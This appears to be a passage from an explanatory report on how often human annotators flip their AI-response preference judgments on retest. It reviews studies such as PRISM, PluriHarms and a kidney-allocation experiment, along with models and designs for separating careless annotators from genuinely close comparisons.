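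People became more consistent with practice in both experiments. They were less consistent when more rounds separated the two showings of a pair, which could mean that they remembered recent answers or that their preferences drifted. Memory is probably not the whole explanation, because whether the two showings fell on the same day made no difference once the researchers controlled for the number of rounds in between. Repeating the pairs in the same order made no difference either, so the flips do not seem to depend on which gambles people had just seen.

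Being more consistent did not lead people to choose higher average payouts. In the first experiment, they became nearly two percentage points less likely to do so each round, and about two points more likely to pick the gamble with the smaller chance of the worst outcome. In the second, they shifted slightly towards the gamble whose worst outcome was better. Average payout is a debatable standard, since a cautious person may reasonably accept less money for more safety, but choices did not clearly move closer to each person's own estimated utilities either.

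Spicer and colleagues suggest that people may have come to rely more on simple rules, but they tested only a limited set of rules, and the changes in the second experiment were small. If annotators do the same, a rising self-consistency score could mean they have stopped thinking about the items.

Dohmen and Gerasimou report more favourable results for practice. They had 308 people make the same 15 choices among lotteries five times, without feedback. By the last round, 57.5 per cent of participants made choices that fitted a single ranking of the lotteries from best to worst, nearly twice the share in the first round. The two studies are compatible because this test measures only whether a person's choices fit together. Someone who always chooses the lottery whose worst outcome is least bad could pass without considering anything else about the lotteries.

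In the same study, about a quarter of participants made choices that fitted a single ranking over all 75 decisions when the ranking could include ties. About half of these people had at least one tie, so some of their changed answers may reflect two lotteries they liked equally. Even with ties allowed, no single ranking fitted the choices of the other three quarters. Exact ties therefore explain much less than Davidson and Marschak feared, although near-ties combined with some random error could explain more.

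Participants in this study could also put off a choice at a small expected cost. They rarely did, and mostly when the lotteries were complicated or none was clearly better. People often choose between options they find hard to compare, even when they could put off the choice.

### From lotteries to long texts

The flip rates in these experiments are a poor guide to how often annotators will flip. In Zurich, the share of students who were inconsistent ranged from 1.5 per cent on the easy pairs to about 50 per cent on the hard ones, so the overall figure depended heavily on which pairs the researchers chose. A company that compares two responses from the same model may have many more close pairs than one that compares a strong model with a weak one.

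Annotators may tremble more often than the participants in these experiments did. Each lottery in the Zurich experiment consists of four numbers, and participants know that their choice may determine what they earn. An annotator may have to read two responses of several hundred words each and will probably never use the one they pick, so it is more tempting to skim or guess. Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden found that trembles became less common with experience, but annotators could lapse more often as they tire over a long shift.

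It is also harder to build a pair of texts in which one is plainly better. Everyone prefers 103 to 98 and can see the difference at a glance. A company could put the wrong date in a copy of one of the messages to the landlord, but an annotator would have to read closely to notice. Even a close reader may lack the knowledge to spot other errors, so picking the worse text does not prove carelessness.

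Annotation also differs from the lottery experiments because annotators sometimes have non-attitudes, meaning they have no basis for preferring either response, as with the two explanations of a foreign tax rule. People choosing between lotteries may be unsure how much risk they want to take, but nearly all of them want more money, so they have some basis for comparing any two lotteries. The lottery experiments therefore do little to explain flips by annotators who have no basis for comparison.

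The separate estimate of closeness is the hardest part of these experiments to apply to AI preference data. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues could use 20 choices to estimate a person's attitude to risk, and from that one number predict how much the person would value any other lottery. Nothing so simple predicts how much someone will value a text. An annotator who likes short messages to landlords may want a long explanation of a tax rule. Researchers can instead ask annotators how strongly they prefer a response or check how much other annotators disagree. But people may misjudge the strength of their own preferences, and annotators can disagree with each other even when each of them values one response much more than the other.

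## How often annotators change their answers in AI preference data

Researchers have rarely asked the same person to compare the same two AI responses twice. The only such retest published in 2025 or 2026 appears to be in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where ten people repeated 75 comparisons. Other recent studies had people repeat different tasks, such as scoring single responses or choosing between hypothetical patients, so their results need some conversion before they can be used as evidence of how often annotators change their answers.

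### Seventy-five comparisons, three days apart

The participants in that study judged answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. Each pair contained one response written with access to personal facts and one written without it. An AI evaluator picked the 15 pairs per person whose responses differed most. Participants could call either response much better or slightly better, or say the two were about the same. The ten who repeated comparisons could not see their earlier choices.

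The annotators preferred the same response both times in 51 of the 75 comparisons, or 68.0 per cent. They did so for 73.9 per cent of the 46 strong preferences and 58.6 per cent of the 29 slight ones, the pattern close comparisons would produce.

The sample is too small to show whether the two rates really differ. The gap between them is 15.3 percentage points, with a standard error (a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance from sample to sample) of about 11 points. The gap is therefore about 1.4 standard errors, and researchers usually want at least 2. If strong and slight preferences were equally stable, a gap this large would still occur about one time in six. Even this calculation overstates the evidence, because it treats the 75 comparisons as independent when they came from only ten people. Two or three inconsistent participants who often answered "slightly better" could have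 produced the whole gap. A study would need about 150 comparisons in each group, four times as many in total, to have a good chance of detecting a difference of this size.

The researchers counted a match only if the participant preferred the same response again, so a move from "A slightly better" to "about the same" counted as a mismatch, just like a move to B. The 24 mismatches (32 per cent) are therefore an upper limit on outright reversals in this sample. The rule also makes slight preferences look less stable, because a slight preference is one step from a tie on the scale and a strong one is two.

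Annotators changed a quarter of their strong preferences within three days, which is more surprising given that the researchers had selected pairs with large differences. But two responses can differ a lot and still be about equally good, like the short and long messages to the landlord. Carelessness could also explain some of these changes, since a person clicking without reading may be as likely to choose "much better" as any other option.

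The researchers modelled only the 291 strong preferences, which indirectly filtered the labels for consistency. They used repeat judgments from ten people to decide which labels to drop for all 87, and nobody had tested most of the dropped labels for consistency.

They compared their reward model's accuracy on those 291 pairs, 72.8 per cent, with the retest rate of 73.9 per cent, and described the model as approaching it. The model may have had more room to improve than this comparison suggests, because the retest rate is only the lowest value that the ceiling on accuracy could take. Suppose a person prefers one response in each pair with a probability of about 85 per cent. Two of their answers will match about 74 per cent of the time, but a model that always predicts their usual choice will match any single answer about 85 per cent of the time. The ceiling is as low as 74 per cent only if,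 for every pair, the person either always gives the same answer or is equally likely to choose either response. The model may therefore have had anywhere from 1 to 12 points left to gain, and the retest rate is uncertain by about 13 points either way.

### Repeated scores in PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in data others had collected. Their choice was limited because the same person rarely rates the same output twice in the more widely used preference datasets. They used two datasets of ratings. The first comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people talked with 21 language models and rated each response by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing it to them. In the second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts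 were, from 0 to 100.

Ghafouri and colleagues called a pair of scores inconsistent if the same person had scored two very similar prompts at least 15 points apart. They chose 15 because it is roughly one standard deviation of the changes in a person's scores. By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9 per cent) and 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (35.7 per cent) were inconsistent.

These percentages measure how often scores shifted past a 15-point threshold, not how often the preferred message changed. Suppose an annotator gives the short message to the landlord 87 on Monday and 54 on Thursday. If the long message gets 40 on both days, the short one wins both times, but if the long message gets 70, the winner changes. If the two messages start at 72 and 70, a three-point drop in the higher score reverses the choice. The threshold therefore counts many changes that would not affect a comparison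 and misses small ones that would reverse a near-tie.

The counts also include differences that may not be inconsistencies. Of the 136 pairs counted as inconsistent in PRISM, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of those had identical responses. In the other 70, the person gave different scores to different responses, perhaps because they liked one more.

A robustness check in the paper's appendix gives a much higher rate of inconsistency for PRISM, 54.9 per cent instead of 19.9 per cent. It uses the same similarity cutoff but includes 43,933 pairs instead of 683. The larger count probably includes different responses to a single message, because PRISM participants rated up to four responses to their opening message and two to each later one. The claim that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4 per cent of pairs is much closer to the higher rate. Neither rate is a reliable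 estimate of how often people contradicted themselves.

PluriHarms has a similar problem. Its 673 pairs of scores come from only seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged four of those prompt pairs not equivalent. In one of the four, the first prompt asks how a named school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details it keeps on its pupils. Someone who rates the second prompt 20 points more harmful is giving the answer the researchers expected, but those scores still count towards the 35.7 per cent of pairs classed as inconsistent. The appendix figures imply that about 106 of the 240 inconsistent pairs were of this kind.

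The three equivalent pairs of prompts are better evidence. People's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points 16.7 per cent of the time. In the most extreme case, one person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. But the average scores for these two prompts also differed, at 79.6 and 64.7, so part of the change was a shared reaction to the wording rather than one person wavering over one item.

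### Sorting 44 repeats by cause

To rule out differences in wording, Ghafouri and colleagues narrowed the PRISM cases to those where the same person had scored the same response, by the same model, to the same prompt. This left 44 cases, in which the scores differed by 15 to 90 points, with an average of 35. They sorted these cases by probable cause.

The researchers classed 57 per cent of the cases as non-attitudes, including one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello". They classed another 32 per cent as constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot. In one of these, a person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another. The researchers attributed 9 per cent to measurement artifacts, such as confusion about the task, and the one remaining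 case to a genuine but unsettled preference.

| Content of the exchange | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Measurement artifact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, such as greetings and thanks | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subjective | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Value-laden | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Task, such as writing a story | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **25** | **14** | **4** | **1** |

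The table is weaker evidence than it looks that the content of an exchange determines why people are inconsistent about it, because the researchers assigned the causes partly by content. In their typical non-attitude, the content is generic or factual and they could think of no plausible preference about it. They say that content informed the sorting without dictating it, but sorting this way was still likely to produce a neat pattern. The scores offer little independent support, because the average difference was similar for non-attitudes (36.5 points), constructed preferences (33.1) and artifacts (31.0).

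The percentages also describe only large discrepancies. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases because the scores were far apart, and they acknowledge that they therefore cannot estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers. A person with no view on greetings may still answer consistently, for example by scoring every one 80. Non-attitudes made up 57 per cent of the selected cases, but that share may not apply to inconsistent labels in other datasets, let alone to all labels.

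The 9 per cent for artifacts is not an estimate of carelessness either. In the published examples, the model had failed and repeated the user's message. One person scored such a reply 1 on one showing and 47 on another. Because the reply was obviously bad, the researchers inferred from the 47 that the person had not read it. If the same person had scored a polite greeting without reading it, the researchers would probably have classified the case as a non-attitude.

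Ghafouri and colleagues respond to the objection that inattention explains their results. They point to annotators who pass attention checks and note that inconsistency varies with content and wording. They also found that age, education, political views and other traits did little to predict inconsistency, and conclude that a few bad annotators are not to blame. This is a reasonable argument against screening people by background. But anyone's attention can lapse, so lapses need not correlate with these traits, and the link with content depends partly on how the researchers sorted the cases.

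It is also unclear how many of the 44 cases were repeats over time. After the opening message in PRISM, the model that the participant had scored highest wrote two responses to each further message. If the two were identical, the participant would have scored the same text twice, side by side. This probably happened when a user thanked a model for some advice and it replied that it was happy to have helped with "tips on better investing your money". The user scored this reply 100 and 50, and that exact exchange is unlikely to have arisen in two separate conversations. If so, the user did not change their mind between occasions, but may have barely touched one slider or used the scores to mark which copy they were choosing. The "Hello" case must have involved more than one occasion, because a single model never supplied more than two responses at a time.

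An annotator who gives the same greeting very different scores may still be consistent when comparing two replies. They may have been unsure what a "Perfect" reply to "Hello" would be, but they would presumably choose the greeting over an insult every time.

### Retests of other kinds of judgment

In a much larger retest of pairwise choices, part of research on AI for medical decisions, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Every session had 60 comparisons, including six that came up twice in each session, with the patients and their attributes in a new order each time. The results cover the 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed every attention check.

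Participants departed from their usual answer between 6 and 20 per cent of the time, depending on the comparison. If p is that rate, the chance that someone answers differently on two showings of the same comparison is 2p(1 − p), which is higher than p. It is about 11 per cent when p is 6 per cent, and 32 per cent when p is 20 per cent. The 32 per cent figure happens to equal the share of mismatches in the memory study, but the two studies used very different pairs.

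Keswani and colleagues also measured closeness separately. They used each person's answers to the comparisons that did not recur to estimate how much weight that person gave to attributes such as years on the waiting list, then used those weights to calculate how far apart the two patients were in each repeated comparison. People changed their answers more often when the patients were closer by this measure. The Zurich lottery experiment used the same approach and found much the same result. Choosing between patients is also more like choosing between lotteries than like reading two long responses, since each patient is a list of eight attributes.

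Haste does not seem to have caused most of the changes, since people who took longer were slightly less consistent. But the attention checks could not have removed all carelessness. If a random click passes a check half the time, someone who clicks at random on a fifth of the comparisons has about an even chance of passing all six checks in three sessions. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell why a particular person changed an answer, even from repeated choices over several sessions, and they recommend also asking people for their reasons.

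Some changed answers may be improvements. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (Markiewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 25 people each labelled manipulation techniques in 30 dialogues, then in about 175 others, and then in the original 30 again. Annotators kept about 65 per cent of their technique labels on average. AI models trained on the second set of labels for the original 30 did slightly better at identifying techniques in the other dialogues, which the researchers take as a sign of growing competence. But the annotators attended a session to clear up misunderstandings after the first round, and the models may have done better because the second set and the test labels both came after that session.

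People can also answer very consistently when the question is narrower. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. They saw some pairs again after a delay, in the opposite order, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original. Agreement within one point is a lenient standard, since a one-point change on the memory study's scale can turn a slight preference into a tie. Annotators judging similarity also don't have to decide whether one merit outweighs another.

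Repeated judgments are easier to collect from AI judges than from people. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports average flip rates near 14 per cent for two AI judges, with large differences between questions. Data on repeated human judgments is scarce, and cost alone does not explain why. Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that repeating 5 per cent of the judgments in a project with 10,000 judgments and a $5,000 cost would add $250. Companies may already collect repeated judgments for quality control without publishing them.

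The 500 extra judgments in that example would measure the flip rate of the whole dataset to within about four percentage points, but they would be much less informative about individual annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. Even with 20 repeats, an annotator whose true flip rate is 20 per cent can easily have an observed rate anywhere from 5 to 35 per cent.

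## Separating careless annotators from close comparisons

If an annotator changes answers 47 per cent of the time on an item that nobody else has repeated, two explanations fit the lapse-and-precision formula equally well. The annotator may be careful but find one response only slightly better, with a utility gap of 0.5, or may click at random three quarters of the time on a pair where the better response is obvious. Showing this person the item fifty more times would measure the rate more precisely, but it would not show which explanation is right.

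Giving an annotator more items doesn't help if nobody else judges the same ones. Someone who reverses their choice on 40 of 100 items may be careful but have drawn mostly near-ties, or may be clicking at random more than half the time on clear items. To tell which, the company needs other people's answers to the same items or some independent reason to think the items are clear.

### Giving several annotators the same repeats

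In a *crossed* design, several annotators each judge the same items twice. For example, four annotators might each judge the same four pairs of responses twice. One pair is the two messages to the landlord. In each of the other three, one response has an obvious fault: a wrong total for a sum, a summary of the wrong article, or a recipe without its main ingredient.

| Annotator | Landlord messages | Sum | Summary | Recipe | Flips |
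|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | flip | same | same | same | 1 |
| Ben | flip | same | same | same | 1 |
| Carla | flip | flip | flip | flip | 4 |
| Dev | flip | same | same | same | 1 |
| **Flips** | **4** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **7** |

Carla changed her answer on three pairs that everyone else answered consistently, so she was probably careless. Everyone changed their answer on the landlord messages, including three people who were consistent on every other pair, so that pair is probably a close comparison. We can't tell from the table whether carelessness or the closeness of the pair caused Carla to change her answer on the landlord messages.

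If the company had repeated only the landlord messages for Ana and only the recipe for Carla, each would have one flip in one repeat, and their records would look identical.

Real results would be messier. Someone who answers without reading still matches their earlier answer half the time, so a real Carla would flip on about two of the four pairs. About half of the annotators would flip on a real near-tie. A company therefore needs far more than four items and four people to tell careless annotators from close comparisons.

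Ghafouri and colleagues propose scoring each annotator by the share of their repeated items on which the answers match, and each item by the share of annotators whose answers match. These scores correspond to the table's rows and columns. However, their cheapest scheme picks each annotator's repeats at random. In their costing example, five annotators divide up 10,000 items, so no item has more than one annotator. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that this scheme cannot identify problem items.

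A crossed set doesn't have to cost more than the random repeats. If all five annotators judged the same 40 items twice, the company would pay for 360 extra judgments. At the paper's price of 50 cents each, they would cost $180 instead of $250. But each annotator would have 40 repeats instead of 100, and each item would have only five.

In the lottery experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, all 103 students saw the same 37 pairs four times. Public preference datasets rarely have this crossed layout. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined four datasets, looking for ones in which different kinds of annotator had judged the same items. He had to reject PRISM, which gives each conversation to one participant, and HelpSteer2, which does not record who gave which score. MultiPref, which he could use, has two crowdworkers and two experts for every comparison, but it was not designed to have any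 of them judge a pair again.

### Estimating annotator and item effects

With a larger table, a company can estimate how much of the flipping comes from each annotator and each item. A common tool is a logistic model:

log(f / (1 − f)) = m + a + d

Here f is the probability that a given annotator flips on a given item, and f / (1 − f) is the odds of a flip. The baseline m reflects how common flips are overall. The annotator effect a is positive for annotators who flip more than average, and the item effect d is positive for items with more flips than average.

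To fit the model, a program can start with every a and d at zero and set m to match the overall flip rate. It then compares the predicted flips with the actual ones. If Carla flipped more often than predicted, it raises her a, and if the landlord messages had more flips than predicted, it raises their d. Each change affects the other predictions, so the program repeats these steps until the predicted totals match the actual ones for every annotator and item.

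Someone who flips on everything, as Carla does in the table, would get an infinite effect. Analysts usually prevent this by assuming the effects follow a bell curve, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. Ghafouri and colleagues fitted a similar model to how much each person's harm ratings varied within a theme, and found more variation between themes than between annotators.

The model can't work if annotators have no items in common. Adding 1 to an annotator's a and subtracting 1 from the d of every item they repeated would leave all the predictions unchanged, so both sets of values would fit the data equally well. Shared items prevent this, because changing an item's d also changes the predictions for everyone else who repeated it.

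Even with shared items, the model fits lapses poorly, because it assumes that carelessness multiplies the odds of a flip by the same amount on every item. In the earlier example, the annotator who clicks at random a fifth of the time has about seven times the careful annotator's odds of flipping on clear items. On near-ties their odds are almost the same, at 0.93 for the careless annotator and 0.89 for the careful one. A single annotator effect averages over both kinds of item, so it will understate the carelessness of someone who repeats mostly near-ties. The simplest remedy is to estimate annotator effects from clear items only. A company could also fit the lapse-and-precision formula directly, with a lapse rate for each annotator and a utility gap for each item.

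### Models that estimate reliability and difficulty together

Researchers have developed other models for cases where several people label each item once and nobody knows the right answers. These models compare each annotator's labels with the others', so nobody has to label the same item twice. Most assume that every item has a right answer, which is a serious limitation for preferences.

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) addresses errors in patient records. Its method needs only the labels and a record of who gave each one. Applied to preferences, it would start by treating the majority choice on each item as provisionally correct. It would then calculate how often each annotator chooses A when A is correct and when B is correct. It would use these rates to recalculate the probability that A is correct on each item, giving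 more weight to accurate annotators. It would repeat both steps until the results stopped changing.

Suppose one annotator who is right 90 per cent of the time chooses A, and two who are right 60 per cent of the time choose B. The first annotator's vote multiplies the odds in favour of A by 9, and each of the other votes divides them by 1.5. If A and B were equally likely to be better before the votes, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of A after them, a probability of 80 per cent, even though B has more votes.

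Dawid and Skene's method can also catch an annotator who always picks the response on the left, because their error rates will show that they pick it whether or not it is correct. Repeating comparisons in a fixed order would miss this annotator. However, the method doesn't measure item difficulty, so an annotator who happens to receive many near-ties will disagree with others more often and seem less accurate.

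Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added a difficulty for each item. In their model, GLAD, the probability that an annotator gives the right label is

σ(ability × easiness)

where σ is the function from the Bradley-Terry formula. Ability plays the part of precision, and easiness plays the part of the size of the utility gap. An annotator with an ability of 1 is right 62 per cent of the time when easiness is 0.5 and 98 per cent of the time when it is 4. The fitting procedure alternates between two steps, as in Dawid and Skene's method. It estimates the right label for each item from the current abilities and easiness, then adjusts those values to make the observed labels more probable. The output is a probable label and a difficulty for every item, and an ability for every annotator.

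In a simulation where half of 1,000 images were hard to label, GLAD got 4.5 per cent of the labels wrong, compared with 8.4 per cent for Dawid and Skene's method and 11.2 per cent for a majority vote. The paper describes 25 good annotators for every bad one, but a majority vote would almost never fail with that mix. The error rates make sense if that ratio was reversed. GLAD also did better than a majority vote when 20 online workers judged whether the smiles in 160 photographs showed real enjoyment. Its labels matched those of two experts 78 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for the majority vote.

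The bad annotators in that simulation labelled every easy image correctly and did badly only on hard ones. Careless preference annotators have the opposite pattern, because their random clicks are most noticeable on clear items. GLAD has no lapse rate, so under the model anyone with positive ability will be right if an item is easy enough. It would therefore represent an occasional random clicker as someone who skims everything. For example, the annotator who clicks at random a fifth of the time is right on 89 per cent of items with an easiness of 4. GLAD would assign this person an ability of about 0.5, which implies 98 per cent accuracy on items with an easiness of 8, when the real figure would be 90 per cent.

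GLAD could also misrepresent unusual tastes. When Whitehill and colleagues added simulated annotators who usually gave the wrong label, GLAD assigned them negative abilities and reversed their votes. Reversing votes is useful if someone has misunderstood the instructions. But if most annotators prefer detailed answers and one consistently prefers short ones, GLAD could treat that person's votes for short answers as evidence for the long ones.

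Such differences in taste do occur. Jha selected the 2,885 comparisons in MultiPref on which both crowdworkers agreed with each other and both experts agreed with each other. The crowdworkers and experts chose opposite winners on 9.2 per cent of them. All four annotators may have found such a pair clear, but under a model that assumes a single right answer, either the item was difficult or two of them were wrong.

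*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) allows each group of annotators to have its own right answer. Its model takes as input the labels, the annotator who gave each one, and each annotator's group. It assumes that an annotator either gives their group's answer or lapses and follows a personal habit, such as often choosing the same label. The fitting procedure searches for the group answers, lapse rates and habits that best explain the labels. The model then outputs each group's answer on each item and a competence score for each annotator, the probability that they do not lapse.

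In simulations, NUTMEG's estimated competence scores had a correlation of 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.58 for a similar model that allowed only one right answer per item. But the simulated annotators always gave their group's answer unless they lapsed, so the result doesn't show how well NUTMEG would work on near-ties. Its assumptions suggest it would work badly, because it has no measure of difficulty and would have to treat a careful annotator's inconsistency as a series of lapses.

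NUTMEG also needs a lot of data on small groups. In one simulation, it needed five labels per item to recover, with 92 per cent accuracy, the answers of a group that made up 30 per cent of annotators. For a group that made up 10 per cent, it would have needed more than 15. On real data, NUTMEG's labels helped models predict how different demographic groups rated politeness, but made no significant difference for offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues think the offensiveness ratings did not vary systematically between the groups.

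### Items that are close for only one person

Even a model with a lapse rate for each annotator and a difficulty for each item would have trouble with an item that is close for one person and clear for another. For example, if Ana finds two messages to a landlord about equally good but Ben always prefers the one that includes dates, Ana will often change her choice when shown the pair again, while Ben almost never will.

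A model that assumes an item is equally close for every annotator can make Ana look careless when she isn't. Suppose half of the annotators find a certain kind of item close and flip 47 per cent of the time, while the other half find it clear and flip 3.5 per cent of the time. The average is about 25 per cent. If Ana is in the first half and repeats ten such items, the model will predict about 2.5 flips, but she will make nearly five on average. The model will attribute the extra flips to carelessness, although she was as attentive as anyone else.

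Two showings are too few to estimate a separate gap for every person and item, but more showings could help with a few disputed cases. A careful annotator who sees an item five times will give the same answer every time in 91 per cent of cases if the item is clear, but in only 10 per cent if it is a near-tie. The company would have to space the showings widely so that annotators don't remember their earlier answers.

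Asking annotators for their reasons requires showing them each item fewer times. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, had four annotators judge whether one sentence followed from another and write a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same people reviewed all the explanations, including their own, without names attached. The researchers classed a label as an error if none of the annotators who had chosen it still accepted their own explanations for it. Annotators accepted 1,712 of their own 1,933 explanations, or 89 per cent.

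In preference data, Ana might first choose the short message because landlords are busy, then choose the long one because it has the dates. If she later accepts both reasons, the pair is probably a near-tie for her. A reason that doesn't fit the response would suggest that she hadn't read it. The method is slow. For 500 items, each annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. Seeing other people's explanations may also have changed some annotators' minds, so a label they later rejected was not necessarily a mistake when they first gave it.

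### How many repeats are enough

Ghafouri and colleagues advise 15 to 20 random repeats, but whether that is enough depends heavily on which items are repeated. Suppose a company repeats 20 items for each annotator and drops anyone who flips on seven or more, which is over 30 per cent. The table applies this rule to the careful annotator and the one who clicks at random a fifth of the time.

| Items repeated | Expected flips, careful | Expected flips, careless | Chance of dropping the careful annotator | Chance of dropping the careless annotator |
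|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 clear items | 0.7 | 4.1 | Almost zero | 9% |
| 20 near-ties | 9.4 | 9.6 | 90% | 92% |
| 20 random items, when half of all items are near-ties | 5.1 | 6.8 | 22% | 55% |

If the company repeats only near-ties, the 30 per cent limit removes almost everyone. If it repeats 20 random items, the limit removes more than a fifth of careful annotators and misses nearly half of the careless ones. With 15 repeats, it would remove 32 per cent of careful annotators, because five flips are enough to exceed the limit. If only a quarter of all items were near-ties, 20 repeats would remove about 2 per cent of careful annotators. A company that doesn't know its share of near-ties therefore can't predict how many careful annotators the limit will remove.

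Clear items work much better, but the limit on flips has to be lower. If the company drops anyone with three or more flips on 20 clear items, it will remove 80 per cent of the careless annotators and 3 per cent of the careful ones. With 40 clear items and a limit of five flips, it will remove 93 per cent of the careless annotators and 1 per cent of the careful ones.

The difference matters most when careless annotators are rare. Suppose a company has 200 annotators, ten of whom are careless. With 20 random repeats and the 30 per cent limit, it would drop about 42 careful people and five or six careless ones. With 20 clear items and a limit of three flips, it would drop about six careful people and eight careless ones. The second rule still removes nearly as many careful annotators as careless ones, so it would be sensible to give people with three flips another set of clear items before deciding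 whether to drop them.

These figures assume that lapses are spread evenly over the work. If someone is careless only in the evenings, 20 repeats in one morning will miss the lapses. The company should spread the clear items over different sessions and sort the flips by time of day, so it can discard the careless sessions and keep the annotator.

Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest using clear items to set limits, though they mainly discuss scores. They recommend choosing responses that are plainly wrong, off-topic or exceptional, measuring how much people's answers vary on them, and setting the limit at 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the average. For the careful annotator's flips on 20 clear items, two standard deviations above the average is about 2.4 flips, which also gives a limit of three.

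Jha's results suggest that pairing a strong model's response with a weak model's is not enough to ensure a clear item. In MultiPref, the majority verdicts of experts and crowdworkers differed on about half of comparisons, whether the two models were close in quality or far apart. Even when one model is much better on average, the two responses can be hard to choose between.

An item may also be clear in one task and ambiguous in another. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had the same annotators score responses one at a time and compare them in pairs. Two people judged each of the 720 items. The items on which they strongly disagreed in one task were mostly different from those in the other, with an overlap of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on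 the item. That may be too strong, because with only two annotators per item, chance alone would make the two sets differ substantially. Still, a company should test its clear items in the format that annotators will use.

### What attention checks miss

An attention check is usually an item with a known right answer that the company hides among the others. The annotator judges it only once, while a repeated item takes two judgments. On 40 checks as clear as the items above, the careless annotator would make about 4.6 mistakes and the careful one 0.7. Judging 20 clear items twice also takes 40 judgments and separates the two annotators almost as well, with 4.1 flips for the careless one and 0.7 for the careful one.

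Repeated comparisons can test annotators without a known right answer. An annotator with unusual tastes may prefer the response that the company considers worse, and will then fail every check against the company's answer. The same annotator will pass a repeated comparison by choosing the same response again.

The main weakness of attention checks is that companies often use too few. Someone who clicks at random on a fifth of items has a 54 per cent chance of passing five checks. Only 9 per cent of such annotators would pass 20 checks, but a company that required a perfect score would also reject 30 per cent of careful annotators. Even they occasionally make mistakes on such clear items.

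More obvious checks reduce that problem. With a utility gap of 8 instead of 4, 99 per cent of careful annotators and 12 per cent of careless ones would pass all 20. But very obvious checks are less useful for detecting people who skim. An annotator with half the normal precision and no lapses would pass each check 98 per cent of the time. On ordinary items with a gap of 2, they would choose the response they value more only 73 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent for the careful annotator. Annotators may also learn to recognise obvious checks and pay attention only to those.

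A company can combine checks with the models described earlier. In Whitehill and colleagues' GLAD model, users can set the labels of items whose right answers they know. These labels provide a standard for judging annotators that does not depend on the majority, and may improve the model's other estimates.

### Response times

Companies can also record how long each judgment takes. Annotators tend to take longer on close comparisons and may answer quickly when they are careless, so response times could help separate these two causes of inconsistent judgments.

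Psychologists often explain the link between closeness and time with a *drift-diffusion model*, in which the annotator keeps a running total of the evidence, starting at zero. The utility gap pushes the total steadily towards one response, while random noise moves it in both directions. The annotator chooses A when the total reaches an upper limit and B when it reaches a lower one. The smaller the gap, the longer the total takes to reach a limit, and the more likely noise is to carry it to the wrong one.

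*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) explains that the model gives the Bradley-Terry formula if one ignores response times. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a version with limits at plus and minus one half, where a choice with a gap of 0.5 takes 0.245 units of time on average and one with a gap of 4 takes 0.12, about half as long.

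Recording the time each choice takes makes it possible to calculate the gap directly. If each choice of A counts as one half and each choice of B as minus one half, the gap is the average choice divided by the average time. For example, with a gap of 0.5, an annotator chooses A in 62 per cent of comparisons, so the average choice is about 0.122. Dividing that by the average time, 0.245, gives 0.5.

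In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) give a more general reason to record response times. Researchers cannot infer what someone prefers from choices alone without assuming something about the random errors. A person might choose A 60 per cent of the time and still value B more on average, if their errors are lopsided. The economists prove that when response times meet a certain condition, the choices do reveal the preference, however the errors are distributed.

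Preference researchers have started to use these ideas. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) adds response times to reward model training, on the principle that faster choices usually reflect stronger preferences. It includes a safeguard to keep small errors in modelling the times from biasing the rewards. Random clicking is a bigger problem for this approach, because a careless annotator's fast answer looks like a strong preference. In the drift-diffusion version above, one random click after 0.06 units of time would suggest a gap of about 8, even if the two responses were equally good. Random choices would cancel out over many repeats, but most items get only one answer from each person.

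Reading time is another difficulty. Some drift-diffusion models allow extra time for taking in the options, and with AI responses that extra time can be most of the total. At 250 words a minute, reading two 300-word responses takes nearly two and a half minutes, so a few seconds of hesitation will be hard to detect. Extreme haste is still easy to detect, because someone who answers after ten seconds cannot have read both responses in full. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend flagging unusually fast answers for review. Slow answers are harder to interpret, since the annotator may have been weighing two good responses or doing something else.

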